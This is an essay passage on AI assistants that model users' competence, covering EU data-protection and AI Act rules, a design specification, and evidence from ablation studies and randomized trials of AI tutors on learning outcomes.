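The first limit should be on what an estimate of someone's ability can be used for. A rough estimate may be good enough for choosing exercises, but in hiring a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Reusing the estimate also makes it less accurate, because students who know that their practice counts towards a grade have a reason to hide their mistakes or copy answers. An employer or school that needs to know what someone can do should test them openly.

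Sharing needs a similar limit, although some of it is justified. Teachers, for example, can use open learner models to see where a class is struggling. A class summary without names is usually enough for that, and a named record can be limited to the course. Keeping an outdated estimate mainly creates a risk that a later owner of the company, a court or a thief will find it.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already covers most of this. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including performance at work, so it applies to a stored estimate of an identifiable user's competence. The company must have a legal basis and a stated purpose, collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and delete them when the purpose ends. Health data get extra protection. People can ask for a copy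 of their data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, object or demand deletion.

In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that candidates couldn't use the right to correct their data to fix wrong answers after the exam. By the same logic, a student can probably demand to see a skill estimate but can't insist on a higher one without grounds.

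The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that sold competence scores to employers could therefore struggle to argue that only the employers were making decisions.

The EU AI Act adds duties for uses it lists as high-risk. In education, those uses include deciding admissions and evaluating learning outcomes, even if only to steer a student's learning, so a tutoring system in a European school may well qualify. The list also covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Some systems with narrow tasks are exempt, but not if they profile people. An assistant that adapts explanations for an adult at home is probably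 not on the list, but it would be covered if a company turned it into a hiring test.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through an amending regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses described here. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties are a year away, but the GDPR already applies in full.

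Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias, which helps developers who want to run fairness audits.

### A specification for an assistant

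None of these laws prescribes a particular display. For the student who found the mistake in his spreadsheet formula, a good entry might read: "Spreadsheet formulas: can probably write simple ones. On 3 November you spotted a shifting cell range without help. I use this to decide how much to explain." The entry gives him evidence he can check and has no progress bar to fill.

The assistant should show:

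- each estimate by subject, in plain words, with its date, the evidence for it and how sure the assistant is
- what the estimate changes, with a note beside any answer that it has made noticeably shorter or simpler
- everyone else who can see it

The user should be able to:

- correct or delete an entry, and see the last answer again without it
- state a preferred level of explanation, which the assistant follows but stores separately from its evidence of what the user knows
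- turn off estimates for one subject or altogether, and have the assistant remember that choice so that it doesn't rebuild a deleted entry from old conversations

The assistant should not store:

- guesses about age, gender, income, health or general intelligence
- judgements of motive, such as "avoids effort"
- an estimate based on a single question
- any estimate that has had no new evidence for a year
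- a copy for an employer, school or insurer, unless the user has knowingly joined a course or test that requires one

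## Testing whether adaptation helps

An assistant could follow this whole specification and still help people no more than one that treats everyone alike. To find out, a developer can first remove a piece of user information and see whether the answers change. If they do, the developer can measure whether people do better work with the adaptive assistant, then measure what they can do without it. The finished work is what counts for the shopkeeper with invoices to send, but unaided performance matters to people who are trying to learn and to anyone who has to check the assistant's work.

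### Removing a piece of user information

In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) ran an ablation test using records from Lynnette, a tutoring system for linear equations. They took 75 half-minute scenarios from sessions in which ten children solved equations with a parent's help, and asked three language models to suggest what the parent should say next. The full prompt included the child's correct steps, the child's wrong steps, the tutor's suggested next step, the skills involved and any hints shown. Five shorter versions each left out one of these. The 75 scenarios and six prompt versions made 450 contexts, and the three models produced 1,350 responses in total.

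Another program converted each response into 3,072 numbers, giving similar numbers to responses with similar meanings. Borchers and Shou then tested whether leaving out an item changed the responses more than chance would. It did in one of 15 comparisons, when Llama 3 70B no longer received the child's wrong steps (p = 0.035). They conclude that even the best model only marginally matched a tutoring system's ability to adapt.

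The one positive result could easily be luck, because 15 independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one such result about half the time. But the 14 negative results are weak evidence too. As the paper describes the method, the chance baseline pairs responses from different scenarios. To count as an effect, leaving out a child's mistakes therefore had to change the response more than switching to another child's equation would, and a sensible adjustment could easily be smaller than that. Some of the items also overlapped. A model given the wrong steps can often work out which skills they involve, so it may not need the skill labels.

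A better ablation test would send the same prompt twice to measure ordinary variation, as in the swapped-profile audit, and would replace information as well as delete it. For example, the profile of the student who can write simple spreadsheet formulas could be changed to say he has never written one. Raters who can't see the profile would then compare the explanations. If they noticed a difference in level in 12% of pairs when the profile stayed the same and in 15% when the entry changed, the assistant would barely be using the entry. If the second figure were 60%, the assistant would clearly be using it, though the changes could still be bad.

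Borchers and Shou tested models from 2024. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a related task. Each prompt listed four to seven exercises on linear functions and indicated which ones a student had mastered. The model had to name every exercise the student was ready for, meaning the student hadn't mastered it but had mastered all its prerequisites. For example, a student who can find a line's slope but not its intercept isn't ready to write the line's equation from a graph.

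Given only descriptions of the exercises, the models produced exactly the right list 61.3% of the time. Asking them to work out the prerequisites first made almost no difference (62.8%), but supplying the prerequisites raised the figure to 96.3%. So current models can use a record of what someone knows if they are also given the subject's prerequisites. The 61.3% may understate their ability, because the order of topics is partly a school's choice and a different order can also be reasonable. Steiner and Hochweber also point out that ordinary code can calculate the right list every time from the prerequisites and the student's record; but nobody has worked out the prerequisites for most of what people ask a general assistant.

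### What tutoring systems achieved

VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring. Systems that gave feedback on each step had an average effect size of 0.76, almost the same as the 0.79 for human tutors. Systems that gave feedback only on final answers averaged 0.31. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from feedback within a problem, which a tutor can give without estimating the student's skill.

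Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 evaluations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. The effect depended heavily on the test, averaging 0.73 on tests written for the evaluation and 0.13 on standardised ones. A test that closely matches the software's exercises makes the software look better, and most new AI tutors will first be evaluated on tests of that kind.

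The largest trial of a Cognitive Tutor had weaker results than either review reported. In *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, Pane, Griffin and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 147 American schools to use the algebra course or keep their usual one. They found no effect in the first year. In the second, high school students using the course scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools, and middle schools had a similar but statistically uncertain gain. Teachers may have needed a year to learn to use the course well, so a short trial can underrate a tool that depends on teachers.

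All of these figures describe whole systems, so they can't show how much the student model contributed. The algebra course, for example, also came with its own textbook and lesson plans.

### Trials of language-model tutors

There is much less evidence on whether tutors built on language models help people learn. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned. One of those ten tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material.

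*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher gave a lesson, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only textbooks and notes.

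During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than students with textbooks, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same, so judging the chatbots by practice scores alone would have wrongly favored both.

The two versions differed in more than their hints, because the researchers gave only GPT Tutor the correct solutions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from students copying wrong answers, which a current model would give far less often. Students who copy correct answers still miss the practice, though, so better models would probably not remove the harm entirely.

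Two trials reported in 2026 had quite different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classes. Teachers in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes continued as usual. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with Gemini, and stronger students gained most. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trial plans and outcomes, lists 24 classes in each group. Students in a class share a teacher, so the trial provides much less evidence than 1,763 separate students would. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

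*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small, similar to those from Khan Academy without one. When few students use a tutor, the average gain can hide a real benefit to those who do. If a tenth of students use a tutor and gain 0.30 standard deviations, the average gain across everyone offered it is only 0.03. But 0.03 is still the average gain a school gets when it buys the tutor for everyone.

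An ordinary chatbot also improved learning in a trial with undergraduates. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use a standard version of ChatGPT with no special teaching instructions. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI.

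The table puts the results side by side. The Turkish figures in standard deviations come from Contractor and Reyes' survey of earlier trials.

| Trial | What one group had | What the other group had | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Ordinary chatbot | Textbook and notes | −0.19 |
| Turkey | Chatbot that gave hints | Textbook and notes | −0.01 |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini in teacher-led lessons | Usual lessons | +0.26 |
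| Undergraduates writing essays | Any AI tool | No AI | +0.21 after a week |

The trials compared different things, so these numbers can't be used to rank the tools. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the sessions and made time for them, while the students in Tennessee had to choose to open the tutor. The undergraduates also used AI differently from the Turkish students. Contractor and Reyes classed only 9% of AI users as having the AI do the work for them, and those users' advantage had faded a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so differences in diligence may explain part of that pattern.

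Converting the gains into years of schooling makes comparison harder still. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, assuming students gain 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The same gain would be worth about a year at the 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations typical of richer school systems.

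Two other experiments show why the choice of comparison matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that Google's LearnLM helped pupils in five British schools correct their mistakes as well as human tutors did. The researchers randomised each session separately, so one pupil could have both kinds of tutor, and the trial couldn't measure what either kind would achieve over a term. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in a three-month study of chess clubs, students who could ask an AI for help at any time made less than half the gains of the comparison group. Contractor and Reyes explain that both groups received automatic tips at key moments, so being able to ask for more help seems to have reduced the students' gains.

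### Adults learning on the job

Most of these trials involved students with a course to pass. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, writing programs with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. They were not significantly faster than the other developers, and they averaged 50% on a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it.

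Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write or repair the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and more curious developers may both ask more questions and learn more. The quiz also came too early to show whether the gap would last.

A lower quiz score doesn't matter for someone who needs a single script and will never use the library again, but a developer who has to maintain the program may have trouble months later. Contractor and Reyes cite another workplace experiment, by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experience may help people learn from finished work, which would be a good reason for an assistant to model how experienced its users are. Neither experiment tested an assistant that adapted to its users'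 experience.

### A trial of adaptation itself

Measuring the effect of a user model requires comparing an adaptive AI tutor with an otherwise identical one that doesn't adapt. Comparing the adaptive tutor with a textbook, or with no AI, can't isolate that effect, because the gain may come from instant feedback, extra practice or patient explanations that would suit any student.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. One group worked through each module's problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other group, a program chose the difficulty of each problem based on an estimate of the student's skill.

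Classic Bayesian knowledge tracing would have worked badly here, because students rarely get a program right on the first try. Even a missing bracket counts as a wrong answer, so the method would have registered almost no learning. Chung and colleagues instead estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. A language model supplied much of the evidence for these estimates by counting serious attempts and judging whether the student used the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer. The program then simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picked the most promising one and gave the student the first problem in it. It repeated this calculation after each problem.

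Among 770 students who took a written exam without digital devices, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, with an uncertainty range of about 0.02 to 0.28. The benefit was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. The adaptive and comparison groups completed about the same number of problems, so extra practice doesn't explain the higher scores.

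This trial is the best evidence here that an estimate of competence can improve learning, but it applies only to choosing exercises. The chatbot's explanations didn't adapt, so the trial didn't test whether simpler words for beginners or shorter answers for experts would help. It also had no group whose exercises adapted only to right and wrong answers, so it's unclear how much the language model's judgements added to the estimate.

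The adaptive group also spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra practice accounts for almost all of the gain, though they acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign how long students worked. If they are right, adaptation helped mainly by keeping students working on problems they found worth attempting. Another way of holding their attention might then work just as well.

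### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

Asking users whether the adaptive answers helped is not a reliable substitute for this work, because people are poor judges of what they have learned. In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, although they did worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than the textbook group, but they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* notes that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

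One likely reason is that following a clear explanation feels like understanding. Someone who follows each step of a solution may not discover until the exam that they can't produce the steps themselves. People may also credit themselves with work the assistant did, and they can't know how they would have done without it.

Ratings can also favour the wrong version because people who give up on an assistant don't usually rate it. Suppose 100 people try each of two assistants. 80 stay with the first and rate it 8 out of 10 on average, while 40 stay with the second and rate it 9. The second looks better only because most of the people it failed left without rating it.

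High satisfaction can accompany either more or less learning. The undergraduates with AI enjoyed the task 11% more and also learned more, but in the KnowSim study, mathematics participants who rated conversations highly tended to learn slightly less. A rating therefore can't replace a test. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will come back, which matters because people can't learn from a tutor they never open, as in Tennessee.

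### A trial for a general assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant should adapt explanations to what it has inferred about each user. It could recruit adults who have signed up for a free spreadsheet course and say they want to learn. They would take a short test and then use the same underlying model for four weeks, in one of four randomly assigned versions:

- a standard version that gives everyone the same kind of explanation
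- an adaptive version that uses its own estimate of each person's skill
- a mismatched version that adapts in the same way, but to the estimate of another participant picked at random
- a version in which people choose their own level and can change it at any time

The study includes a mismatched version, in which the assistant adapts to its estimate of a stranger, because adaptation changes several things at once. It may make answers shorter or add examples, which could help anyone. If people learn as much from answers adapted to a stranger as from answers adapted to them, the assistant's knowledge of them isn't what helps. Every version would have to give the same facts and safety warnings, and participants would have to agree beforehand that they might get badly pitched explanations.

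The company should assign each person to one version of the assistant, rather than assigning each conversation separately, because people keep what they learn from one version when they switch to another. It should test everyone a week after the course, without AI, on new problems that need the same skills. The analysis should include people who stopped using the assistant, since a version can fail by driving people away. Changes in behaviour wouldn't be enough to show that a version helps people learn, since the Help Tutor improved how students used hints but didn't change their geometry scores.

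A small trial would probably miss the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, a trial needs roughly

people in each group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

Detecting an effect of 0.15, as in Taipei, takes about 700 people per version. If scores on the initial test have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the company can adjust for them and needs only about 360 per version. Four versions would then need around 1,450 people, plus extra for dropouts. A company with millions of users can recruit that many far more easily than a university laboratory can.

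The results might look like this:

| Version | Correct with the assistant | Correct alone, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 60% |
| Mismatched | 81% | 58% |
| Adaptive | 86% | 65% |
| Chosen level | 86% | 65% |

In this case, people learn more when the assistant adapts to them than when it adapts to someone else, so the estimate of their competence helps. But people who pick their own level from a menu do just as well, so the company would have no reason to build hidden profiles of its users' competence.

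A separate trial should test adaptation with people who only want to finish a task. It should measure how long they take, whether the result is right, and how many of the assistant's mistakes they catch. A short explanation might save an expert two minutes on an invoice but might leave a beginner unable to notice that the total is wrong.
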